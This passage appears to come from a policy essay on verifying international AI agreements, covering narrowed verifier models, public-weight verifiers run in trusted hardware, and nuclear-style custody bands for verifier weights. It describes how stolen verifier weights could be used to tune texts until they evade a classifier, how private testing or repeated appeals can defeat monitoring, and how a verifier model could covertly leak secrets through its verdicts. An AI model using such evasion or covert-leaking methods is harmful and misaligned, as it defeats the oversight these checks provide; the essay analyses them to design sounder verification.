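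Someone who steals such a classifier gets no general ability, because it can only score texts. But the thief can use the weights to calculate which changes to a text lower its score fastest, and keep making such changes until the text passes. A small model is also quick to smuggle out. At one byte per weight, 224 million weights would take only three weeks to send over a link of one kilobit a second. However, a specialist model takes little compute to retrain, so the inspecting state could replace it every few weeks.

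### Keeping knowledge outside the weights

The inspecting state could also leave sensitive knowledge out of the model and supply it in reference files that the verifier reads during a check. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can use such files. On their test of 1,000 questions about biology papers, the models did well when the question came with the paper's abstract. They suggest that companies could keep sensitive knowledge in databases that only trusted users may consult.

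The advantage of keeping information in files outside a verifier's weights is that the state can change or withdraw the files, or have the machines wiped after each check, but it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied. A thief who copies only the weights gets none of the files' contents.

But files are easier to steal than weights. A library of a million tokens takes up about four megabytes and could be sent out over a one-kilobit-per-second link in about nine hours. The files also have to get into the auditing environment. Cankaya's design checks that both states have signed code before it runs, and the monitored state might ask for the same rule for files. No government would send classified weapon designs to a rival for signature. The monitored state could sign an encrypted file without reading it, but it would then have to accept instructions to the verifier that it had never seen.

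The experiment also does not show that a model given the right files could do a verifier's work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, and a model that can look up such answers may still fail to recognise a weapons project that its owners describe as pest control. A thief who took both the files and the weights would also have the verifier's full ability, since none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Circuit breaking did stop models from using supplied text on the forbidden subject, as long as nobody fine-tuned them, but it would also stop a verifier from using the inspecting state's own files.

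### Whether a verifier needs the knowledge it leaves out

To recognise forbidden work, a verifier may need the knowledge that its owner wants to leave out. Rathi and Radford tested something close to this by training a simple classifier on each model's internal signals to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The classifier worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

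Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with the strictest token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused the others. A model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that, to refuse correctly, a model trained on filtered tokens only has to detect that a text is unlike its training data.

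The filtered models struggled, however, to tell neurology from infectious disease. A verifier without the forbidden knowledge could probably notice that a record is about pathogens, but it would have trouble telling a vaccine project from a weapons project. Hospitals, universities and drug companies all work with pathogens, so flagging the whole subject would cause false alarms at nearly all of them. If the verifier flags records that look unfamiliar, the monitored state could also evade it by describing its project in everyday words.

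One option is to put the knowledge into a specialist model, where it is harder to misuse. A classifier cannot write out a recipe, but if it could tell a working step from a useless one, scientists in a weapons programme could use it to rank their ideas. How much dangerous knowledge a specialist needs depends on the question it has to answer. When Rathi and Radford took half of their classifier's early training text from medical papers, its F1 score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of texts and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. Recognising a subject therefore seems to take little expert reading. Their experiments did not test judging intent within the subject, which probably takes much more.

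Leaving out AI research would be harder than leaving out biology. In the largest suppressed model in *DETER*, error rose most on medical questions, by 4.09, compared with 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general questions, so removing a subject also damages performance on related ones. Programming and statistics are related to AI research, and a verifier needs both to find a hidden training run in a large program. None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of AI research.

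### Whether general reasoning can be left out

Narrowing may also leave in place what a thief most wants, which is general ability. These methods are meant to remove one subject from a model and keep everything else. If the inspecting state filtered all of biology out of a verifier that scored 167 on Epoch AI's index, a trailing state that stole it could still gain several points of general ability over the best public models. It could then restore the biology by fine-tuning on its own papers.

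O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. They did not try to remove reasoning ability, which seems to be spread even more widely, because a model can learn to follow an argument from a court judgment, a detective story or a washing machine manual. A developer cannot filter out all such documents and still have a useful model.

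The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to removing a skill instead of a subject. They could separate multiplication from addition because every problem was labeled with its operation, but nobody can label the sentences that teach a model to reason only about treaties.

An inspecting state could skip only the last stage of training, in which developers teach a model to use computers and work for hours on its own. A verifier in an isolated room needs few of those skills. But Rathi and Radford argue that the early stage of training, on large amounts of text, gives a model its abilities indiscriminately and that later training only draws them out. If they are right, a thief with its own AI companies could supply the missing stage. That might still be expensive, but none of these experiments measured the cost.

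The more promising reply is to use several specialists instead of one generalist. One might read chemistry, another code, and another account patterns in an influence campaign. Each would be useless outside its subject, and stealing all of them would not give the thief a general model. Explicit instructions could replace some of the reasoning, as they did when weak monitors compared two runs of a model.

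Specialist verifiers can miss a project that spans their fields. If a group splits a weapons project into a question about storing a chemical and another about spraying equipment, each specialist may classify the question it receives as ordinary. Detecting the project requires connecting the two questions. A human inspector could do this, but would then have to see the records. A general model could also do it, but it would be another target for theft unless it were weak or its weights were already public.

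Narrowing a verifier is therefore most useful for limiting the facts a thief can get from it. An inspecting state can keep secrets and weapons knowledge out of a verifier fairly reliably by never training it on them. To reduce the general ability a thief gains, the state has to use a weaker model or give up having a general-purpose one.

### The precedent of warhead detectors

Arms-control engineers have previously built deliberately limited inspection machines that confirm an object in a container is a real warhead without revealing its design. Brubaker (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes two methods. Inspectors can check whether the object has agreed properties or compare it with a template, a measurement taken earlier from a known warhead.

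Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) uses templates. It measures the gamma rays from a container and sorts them by energy into 16 groups. The counts in those groups are enough to identify the object inside, as Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. Starting in 1994, an earlier version confirmed the identity of plutonium parts in sealed containers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads.

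Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a similar system, Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET). It combines hardware, software and inspection procedures to keep sensitive data from inspectors, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*. The US energy and defence departments tried it in exercises and demonstrations. With both CIVET and TRIS, inspectors see only a go or no-go result. Britain and Norway began work in 2007 on an information barrier that would also give only a pass or a fail. They wanted it to be "robust, simple and relatively inexpensive" (UK government, 2010).

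The engineers kept these machines simple to make them easier to examine, not to deter theft. The host state had to be sure that no design secret could leak out, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged the result. Even so, Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, calls the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that can be authenticated the "crux of the issue". Nobody worried that a thief would take the detector for its abilities, because gamma-ray detectors are ordinary laboratory equipment and the secret was in the warhead.

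Limiting the output carries over well to AI, because a verifier that returns only a verdict protects the monitored state's records and gives anyone trying to distill it little data to train on. Some of the method also carries over, since comparing a model's fingerprint with a list of approved models resembles template matching, and a check with explicit instructions resembles the test for agreed properties.

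Judgement checks are not as simple as the TRIS machine. The gamma rays from a plutonium part follow from its physics, but a state can phrase a forbidden request in endless ways. A TRIS template would take up 32 bytes, at two bytes for each number. The classifier that Rathi and Radford trained to spot medical words would take up about 450 megabytes, and two governments could not examine it the way they could examine the template.

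The history of nuclear treaties offers some support for starting with a limited verifier. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) studies three kinds of treaty and finds that the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones and had no known major failures. The weaker systems did fail, as when Iraq came close to building a bomb while international inspectors still concentrated on the nuclear facilities that states had declared. A set of specialist verifiers could fail in the same way if a state cheats in a subject that none of them covers.

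## Using a verifier whose weights are already public

A thief gains nothing by stealing weights that anyone can download. If two states chose a public model as their verifier, they could run it in any number of buildings without guarding the weights, and they would not need to weaken it or remove its knowledge of certain subjects first. The monitored state could also examine the verifier. However, a state planning to cheat would have its own copy of the verifier from the first day.

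### Auditor in a box

*Auditor in a box* (Rinberg et al., 2026) describes a prototype that runs a public language model inside the trusted execution environment itself. Rowstron's auditor instead did its reasoning with a closed model on Google's servers.

The two parties first write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and what may leave the box. Each step is either a short program or a question to a named model. Both parties sign the plan, and the hardware proves to them that it is running exactly what they signed. They encrypt their data so that only the box can read it, and each receives the agreed output. An ordinary program controls that output and can limit it to one bit per run. With that limit, no more than one bit per run would get out even if planted text took over the model completely.

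The accused party can appeal a mistaken flag by showing that a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo, removes it. It can also propose another question whose answer shows that the flag was a mistake, for example by establishing that what looked like a public figure's name is an internal product name. The box judges the appeal using prompts that both parties have signed. It records every appeal and rejection in a public ledger that it can only add to, so others can see if a party kept trying small changes until one worked.

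Rinberg and co-authors think appeals could settle nearly any dispute, because a wrongly accused party always has evidence that clears it, so they would make the model more suspicious and accept more false alarms. This seems too optimistic for a treaty. The evidence that clears a state may be a military secret, and correcting a typing error cannot prove what a project is for. In Cankaya's design, a corrected record would also no longer match its hash, so the correction could explain the flag but not replace the record.

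The ledger records only what happens inside the box, so a cheating state with its own copy of the model could test appeals on it at home until one succeeded, then file only that one. Its entry would look just like an honest state's.

So far the prototype runs example plans on commercial hardware. In one, a user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them is about work. An example plan for monitoring uses Gemma 4 31B, a public Google model with 31 billion weights. The demonstration is not secure, because anyone can sign in as either party and see the other's data. Nobody with a real motive has tried to break it.

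The box can prove that an agreed check took place, but not that nothing forbidden happens elsewhere. For audits of AI companies, Rinberg and co-authors suggest an independent evaluator who works inside the company and regularly confirms that the checks are still connected to the real systems. A treaty could rely partly on Cankaya's network taps for this.

### What both sides can examine

The design needs a model that classifies reliably and that both sides can examine. Nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at its billions of weights, but each state can use a hash to confirm that the agreed model is running, and can test the model on any inputs it chooses. These checks do not rule out a hidden backdoor.

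A commenter on *On TEEs for privacy preserving monitoring in AI governance* argues that a law could require chip makers to let outside experts audit their designs under a confidentiality agreement. States could examine a verifier in the same way without publishing its weights, but such agreements work because a court can punish whoever breaks them, and no court could do that to an intelligence service.

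Public weights also suit Cankaya's auditing environment, which is meant to have no component that both states must trust, apart from simple analogue parts that both can inspect. Each state could download the model itself and load it onto its own cluster. The inspecting state would not have to send secret weights over a link that its rival can watch, and the protected hardware would have to hide only the records.

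### What a cheating state can study

Rinberg and co-authors acknowledge that either party can study an identical copy of the model offline for as long as it likes. They assume that neither party wants to be caught, but a state that has privately tested its violations on its own copy has less reason to fear detection.

In the earlier example, 300 random checks had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation, and private testing cut that to about 14 per cent. With a secret verifier, the state can test privately only if it has stolen the weights. If the chance of an unnoticed theft is 20 per cent, the overall chance of catching a violation with a secret verifier is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 14 ≈ 79 per cent.

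One advantage of a public verifier is that the inspecting state knows the inspected state has access to the weights. It can plan for the worst and run 6,000 checks instead of 300, although this multiplies the false alarms by twenty and does not help against a violation that the verifier never flags. If a secret verifier were stolen without the inspecting state noticing, that state would keep running 300 checks and believe the results.

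### Five unpublished models and a vote

One commenter on the *Auditor in a box* post suggested keeping the model unpublished, which would make it much harder to prepare against. Only the auditor would need to trust it. The other party's main worry would be that the model might leak secrets through its verdicts, for instance by making a false accusation whenever it sees a particular training technique. The commenter thought a few leaked bits might be acceptable. Alternatively, five companies from five countries could each supply a model, and only the majority verdict would leave the box, so at least three models would have to collude to leak anything.

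If a verifier checks 10,000 records a day and normally flags 1 per cent of them, the pattern of its verdicts could carry about 800 bits a day, or a hundred characters of text. A vote among five verifiers is therefore worth having, but it means guarding five sets of weights, each of which could help an attacker evade detection.

To slip a violation past the vote, a cheating state would need to know the blind spots of three models. If it has a 20 per cent chance of stealing each one, and the thefts are independent, its chance of getting at least three is

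10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8 per cent,

compared with 20 per cent for a single model. But its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The vote protects against evasion and makes it more likely that somebody steals a capable model, so it suits weak models better than strong ones.

If all five models were in the monitored state's building, the thefts would probably not be independent, because a thief could take them all in one break-in. If every cluster ran all five models, ten data centres with three clusters each would also need 150 copies instead of 30.

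A majority vote could also make the verdicts more accurate. If five models were each as good as Claude Fable 5 was at finding errors in physics, and their mistakes were independent, a vote would flag 87 per cent of violations, compared with 73 per cent for one model. False alarms would fall from 390 to about 6 per 10,000 records. But if each model recognises fewer than half of the violations, a vote catches fewer than one model would. Five models like Kimi K3 would flag 30 per cent instead of 39, though with far fewer false alarms. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the gains would be smaller.

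Choosing the five countries would itself require negotiation. If the United States and China each picked two friendly countries, the fifth would decide every contested case, so both would have reason to pressure its government.

### Mixed designs

The states could also use a public model and keep something else secret or undecided until the last moment. The table compares these designs with the two extremes.

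| Design | What is worth stealing | What a cheating state can study without theft |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, public questions | Nothing | The whole verifier |
| Public model, secret questions | The questions | The model, with guessed questions |
| Random choice among public models | Nothing, if nobody can predict the choice | Every candidate |
| Public model with secret fine-tuning | The fine-tuned weights | The original model |
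| Five unpublished models with a vote | Five sets of weights | Nothing |

**Secret questions.** In Xu's leak test, what the monitors caught depended heavily on their instructions, so a state that knows the model but not the question cannot be sure what will pass. *Auditor in a box* describes a way to keep questions secret even though both sides sign the plan. In its monitoring example, the two parties sign a policy on what the company may ask. The company then submits its question privately, and the box rejects it if it falls outside the policy.

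A public model makes that decision, so the inspecting state could rehearse as well. It could look for a question that seems to comply with the policy but asks for more than it allows, although the limit on the output would restrict what the state learned. Questions are also easy to steal, since a set of 2,000 tokens would take about a minute to send over a one-kilobit-per-second link. But the inspecting state can replace stolen questions just as easily, which it cannot do with a model.

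Approval tests for new models need the same secrecy, because a developer that knows the questions can train for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run such tests in protected hardware so that neither the model nor the questions leak, even if the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The team tried a prototype on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights are public.

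Rinberg and co-authors suggest approving several public models and letting the box pick one at random for each run. A cheating state would have to prepare violations that pass all of them. Suppose it finds a kind that four of five models miss and the fifth always catches. At a 1 per cent violation rate, 300 checks would have a 45 per cent chance of catching at least one violation, and 1,500 checks a 95 per cent chance. If all five models miss this kind, the chance is zero. It is uncertain how often a violation that passes four models would also pass the fifth, and public models that learned from the same closed models may have similar blind spots.

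The inspecting state could also choose the verifier later, rechecking old records with public models that did not exist when the monitored state created them. This seems the most useful of these designs because the verifier stays unpredictable and no one has to guard a secret. It works only as long as good new public models keep appearing.

The inspecting state could download a public model and secretly train it further on examples of violations. A thief would gain little general ability, because the original model is already public, but the fine-tuned weights would help a violator evade detection and might contain secrets from the training examples. The monitored state could not examine the changes and would have to worry about what else the training had added. Weaknesses it found in the original model might also survive the fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have measured how many would. If most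 do, keeping the fine-tuned weights secret would do little to prevent evasion.

Rinberg and co-authors also propose a smaller secret. Each party would place its own hidden filter, a small model, in front of the public model to detect planted instructions. The filters could read the data but send out only a few bits. A thief could copy a filter quickly, but its small size would also let the owner replace it often.

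### How good public models are

The theft problem disappears only if a public model can do the verifier's job. In several measurements from 2026, the best public models were three to six months behind the best closed ones in general ability.

- Epoch AI's average of four months, for January to May, counts a public model as having caught up when its score is statistically hard to tell from the closed model's. The lag is six months if the public model has to score higher. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be wider.

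- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September. It also estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete on their own.

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

Mozilla's figures also suggest that public models are catching up. The length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, public models would catch up in about 11 months. That is hard to believe, because some of them seem to have improved partly by learning from closed models' answers.

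Private tests show larger gaps, but *How far behind are open models* gives a reason the tests may exaggerate them. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where the models may perform worse. In an auditing environment, the states would run the weights themselves.

Public models are weaker at hacking than the best closed models, which matters because a verifier may have to find hidden programs in code. The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most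 of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

A model only a few months behind the best can still be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested in July, reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a test with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

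These tests measure attack skills, but a verifier's work would be closer to defence. Still, a monitored state could use a leading closed model to write its code, and a public verifier would then have to find anything hidden in it. Kimi K3 also did much worse than Fable 5 at finding errors in physics. Public models are probably good enough for catching open violations and for comparisons with explicit instructions. The evidence so far suggests they are not good enough for finding hidden code or disguised weapons work.

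The best public models are also large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per weight, one copy needs 35 Nvidia H100 chips, so an auditing environment with a copy on each of three clusters would need 105.

### Who keeps publishing

Nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, even in a crisis, but the publisher could stop releasing new models. If the leading model gained 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index and the best public model did not improve, a gap of 8 points would grow to 23 within a year.

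PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Chinese companies led in public models for most of 2026, and describes new models from the American companies Nvidia and Reflection. The French company Mistral has released the weights of its Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A treaty would therefore not depend on one country for its verifier, but the strongest public model may well come from the state it is supposed to check. That state's government could press the model's developer to leave a weakness in the next version. Choosing at random among models from several countries would reduce this danger.

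Governments may also restrict publication. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on public weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged policymakers in a July letter not to ban public weights, arguing that they strengthen defence and make flaws easier to find. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that public weights make safeguards easier to develop.

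An agreement to limit advanced AI might itself ban the publication of model weights, which would cut off the supply of verifiers. The states could make an exception and jointly publish a model to use as the verifier. But if it were better than the existing public models, criminals and every other government would get the same improvement. That would be worse than a theft in one respect, because a thief might keep the weights to itself.

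## Custody rules that depend on the verifier's capability

States can avoid guarding a verifier's weights if they use a public model and accept what it misses. A stronger or secret verifier needs a custody arrangement, and which arrangement is acceptable depends on the model's capability. For about half a century, governments have set the level of protection for nuclear material by how useful the material would be to a thief, and several AI companies plan to do something similar with their models.

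### How governments grade nuclear material

INFCIRC/225 is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) set of recommendations for guarding nuclear material. The agency published it in 1975 and has revised it five times, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The current version is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It is not binding by itself, but some agreements between supplier and buyer countries make it binding for the material supplied, as *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* explains.

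INFCIRC/225 sorts nuclear material into three categories, and Category I needs the strictest protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces the category thresholds in *Appendix M to Part 110*. The table gives the thresholds for unirradiated material.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
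| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | | | 10 kg or more |

The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* ranks nuclear material by how readily someone could use it in a secret bomb, or to make more material for one. The category therefore depends on enrichment as well as quantity. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 fall into Category I at 20 per cent enrichment, Category II at 15 per cent and Category III at 5 per cent.

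A country can reduce the protection a site needs by switching to less enriched uranium, much as an inspecting state can by choosing a weaker verifier. According to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), more than 20 countries have pledged not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities, and to convert or close existing reactors that use it as soon as they can. Nigeria and Poland have since eliminated their stocks. INFCIRC/225, which tells states how to guard dangerous material, contains no explicit guidance on how to do without it.

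### Security levels for model weights

The American research institute RAND interviewed 32 experts and developed a comparable scale for AI in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target |
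| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL3, only a few people may use the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. Guards also sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a machine. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and a ban on other devices near the equipment. SL5 probably requires purpose-built facilities and hardware, which take years to plan.

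A verifier whose weights are secret should have at least SL3 protection, because SL2 does not cover insiders. According to NTI, nearly every documented nuclear theft or act of sabotage whose details are known involved at least one insider. The known leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model also involved people with legitimate access.

A verifier is easier to isolate than a commercial model, which RAND assumes has to be online for its users. A verifier can work over a link of a few kilobits a second, so SL4's limits on output would hardly affect its work.

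But a verifier in the monitored state's data centre has an adversary as its host. RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government that wants to copy the weights unnoticed. It warns that companies will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. The monitored state would control the power supply, the roads and the police. A site could meet SL5, which describes protection against very capable intruders, and still not protect the verifier from the state that owns the site.

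### What AI companies have promised

At least 12 companies have published policies that describe how their tests and safeguards will change as their models become more capable, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The number more than doubled in 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 12 such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the South Korean company Naver.

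Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known example, originally defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security standard. Anthropic said it had put ASL-3 in place, which was meant to protect weights from most attackers. ASL-4 was meant to protect them from states, and Anthropic was to reach it by the time a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and it did not seem to be on track. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than security level 4 (SL4), and only for models that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

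Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so these details may have changed, but no leading developer seems to claim SL5 today. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach that level. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds no sign that the US government will force companies to act, and finds that companies have strong incentives to do little.

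Weak security at the companies also limits what strong security at a verifier can achieve. RAND's list of attacks includes targeting a less secure copy of the same data. If the leading state's best model scores 167 and its developer protects it at SL3, a thief who wants general ability will steal from the developer. SL5 protection for a verifier that scores 166 would then mainly protect its evasion value.

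The companies' thresholds depend on what a model can do. Custody rules between states also have to depend on what everyone else's models can do, because a verifier that one state would want to steal may be useless to another.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

An owner of plutonium can discover a theft by weighing what is left, but copying model weights leaves the original in place. A state that splits 6 kilograms of plutonium equally among four sites has 1.5 kilograms at each, which is Category II instead of Category I. Spreading thirty copies of a verifier across ten data centres gives no similar benefit, because every copy is complete and a thief needs only one. Police have sometimes recovered stolen plutonium, but nobody can recover copied weights.

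Stolen plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, so governments can leave their quantity thresholds for it unchanged for decades. A 1980 convention, printed in East Germany's official gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987), has the same quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium as INFCIRC/225 does today. A stolen verifier's general ability may be worth having for only a few months, so states would have to re-rate verifiers several times a year.

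Finally, INFCIRC/225 advises governments on guarding material in their own countries, mainly against terrorists and criminals, whereas the main threat to a verifier is a hostile state. NTI thinks nuclear security now has to account for threats from states as well, although this goes beyond the IAEA's traditional remit.

### Four bands

A state that already has a model at least as good as the verifier, or can download one, has no reason to steal the verifier for its general ability. Such a state is therefore the safest host, and security only has to be strong enough to keep everyone else out.

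This gives four bands. Let v be the verifier's score, w the best public model's score, t the score of the weakest treaty party's best model, and l the score of the leader's best model. Any party can use the public model, so t is at least w.

- Band A: v ≤ w
- Band B: w < v ≤ t
- Band C: t < v ≤ l
- Band D: v > l

If the weakest party has nothing better than the public models, t equals w and band B is empty. No treaty or institute uses these bands, which extend the theft-value arithmetic. The security levels in the table are untested judgements.

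| Band | Acceptable places | Guards | Security level | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any state's data centre | The host's own, with a hash comparison to show that all copies are the same | None if the weights are public, at least SL3 if they are secret | The inspecting state, if it fears private testing |
| B | Any treaty party's data centre | The host's, with visits by the other parties | SL3 or SL4, against outsiders | A party that suspects another of passing the weights to an ally |
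| C | The leader's data centres, or a neutral site | The leader's at home, mixed teams at a neutral site | The leader's usual standard at home, SL5 at a neutral site | The trailing state |
| D | One jointly guarded site | Mixed teams, with the decryption key split between the parties | SL5, against every party and the host | Everyone, the leader most of all |

The parties could borrow many of the safeguards from existing proposals. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, using sensors that the inspecting state installs but that can send it only an alarm. Inspectors would come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. Nuclear plants have a similar practice. According to NTI, after an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in 2014, Belgium required two or three people to be present for more kinds of work.

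Cost is another reason to use a few well-guarded sites in the higher bands. Cankaya wants the entire verification system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has published a price for SL5, but ten separate SL5 sites would probably exceed that budget.

### A worked example

Suppose the best public model scores 159 on Epoch AI's index, the trailing state's best model 162 and the leader's 167. A neutral host has no model of its own, so it relies on the public one. The table shows how many points each party would gain by stealing verifiers of different strengths.

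| Verifier's score | Band | Leader | Trailing state | Neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 161 | B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 166 | C | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 170 | D | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The neutral host has the most to gain from stealing the verifier in every band except A, because it has the weakest model. A small country would lack the data centres to use the weights at scale, although it could sell or trade them. A neutral host with a strong AI industry would gain less from theft, but the two states might trust it less.

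If the verifier at 157 has public weights, both states can install it wherever they like. The machines running it still need protection against tampering. The verifier is also 10 points behind the leader's best model, so it may miss disguised violations.

Both states can keep copies of a verifier at 161 in their own data centres, because each already has a more capable model. They also share an interest in keeping the verifier away from outsiders. At the recent rate of progress, public models would reach 161 in about seven weeks, so a gang that needs two months to get stolen weights running would gain nothing. SL3 might therefore be enough against gangs. States outside the treaty are faster and better equipped, and keeping them out would take SL4.

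If the verifier at 166 were in the trailing state's data centre, that state could steal it and close 4 points of the leader's 5-point lead. Closing the same gap through its own research would take more than three months, so the leader would refuse to put the verifier there.

The leader could offer to keep the verifier at home, but the trailing state would refuse to send its records there. At a neutral site, the leader would give up control of the weights and the trailing state would give up control of its records. The host would have to grant the site legal protection from its own police and courts. Both states would need guards there, because the host could gain 7 points.

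Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider a neutral data centre that both sides have verified. They think that, with a serious effort, combining such a centre with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres could work within a few years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They list building small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the unsolved problems, and they warn that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested under attack.

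If one party had built the verifier at 170 alone, that party would be the leader and the verifier would be in band C. A band D verifier therefore has to come from another source, such as joint training by the parties or a treaty that makes them delete their strongest models and keep one for inspections. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources verifiable even today, because a joint institution normally shows its members enough to prove that nobody is misusing what they contribute. One of their precedents is the European Coal and Steel Community.

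No party could hold such a model alone. The states would need a jointly guarded site with SL5 security against both of them and the host, all of whom would know the building. They would have little apparent reason to take the risk, since a verifier at 166 is already almost as capable as the best model it has to check. Band D makes sense only if the states suspect each other of hiding models much stronger than any they have declared.

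### A stronger verifier at the leader's sites

The states could install the verifier at 166 in the leader's data centres and the one at 161 in the trailing state's. Neither state could gain general ability by stealing the verifier it hosts. Each verifier would be only one point behind the best model whose records it reads, so the two verifiers would be about equally capable relative to the models they inspect. The treaty could apply one rule to both states, that a verifier may go only into a building whose owner already has a model at least as good.

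Only the leader can build a model that scores 166, so it would be supplying the verifier for its own sites. It could hide a backdoor in the model, and since it already has the weights, it could privately test its violations against it for as long as it liked. The trailing state would have little reason to trust the result.

The trailing state could instead supply its own best model, at 162. The leader would gain no general ability from stealing it, but the verifier would be 5 points behind the model it had to check. The trailing state would also risk revealing how it builds its models. RAND notes that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five levels of protection for such know-how, which usually is not contained in a single file and can leak in a short conversation. The bands do not measure this kind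 of loss. A state could avoid it by supplying a verifier built only with published methods, though that verifier would be somewhat less capable.

Using both models at the leader's sites would be better than using either alone. The leader's model would catch more honest mistakes and careless violations, and the trailing state's model would be harder for the leader to rig. If inspectors looked into every record that either model flagged, they would have more false alarms, but a hidden flaw in the leader's model would no longer be enough to conceal a violation.

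Custody is simpler at the trailing state's sites, because the leader can supply the verifier and has to worry only about what the host might take. An older model would be good enough. Once the trailing state's own models pass 166, which would take a little over three months at 15 points a year, the verifier from the leader's sites falls into band B and the leader can send it to the trailing state's sites. Whether to hand over a model would still depend on how the leader thinks the recipient might use it. Harack and colleagues similarly consider agreements to transfer AI resources verifiable only if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse.

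A state may also refuse to be the one with the weaker verifier, because the arrangement would publicly rank the two countries' AI. Neither the United States nor China is likely to sign a treaty that identifies it as the trailing state. They could agree on the rule and keep the scores confidential, but anyone who knew which verifier was at which site could work out the ranking.

### Uncertain scores and hidden models

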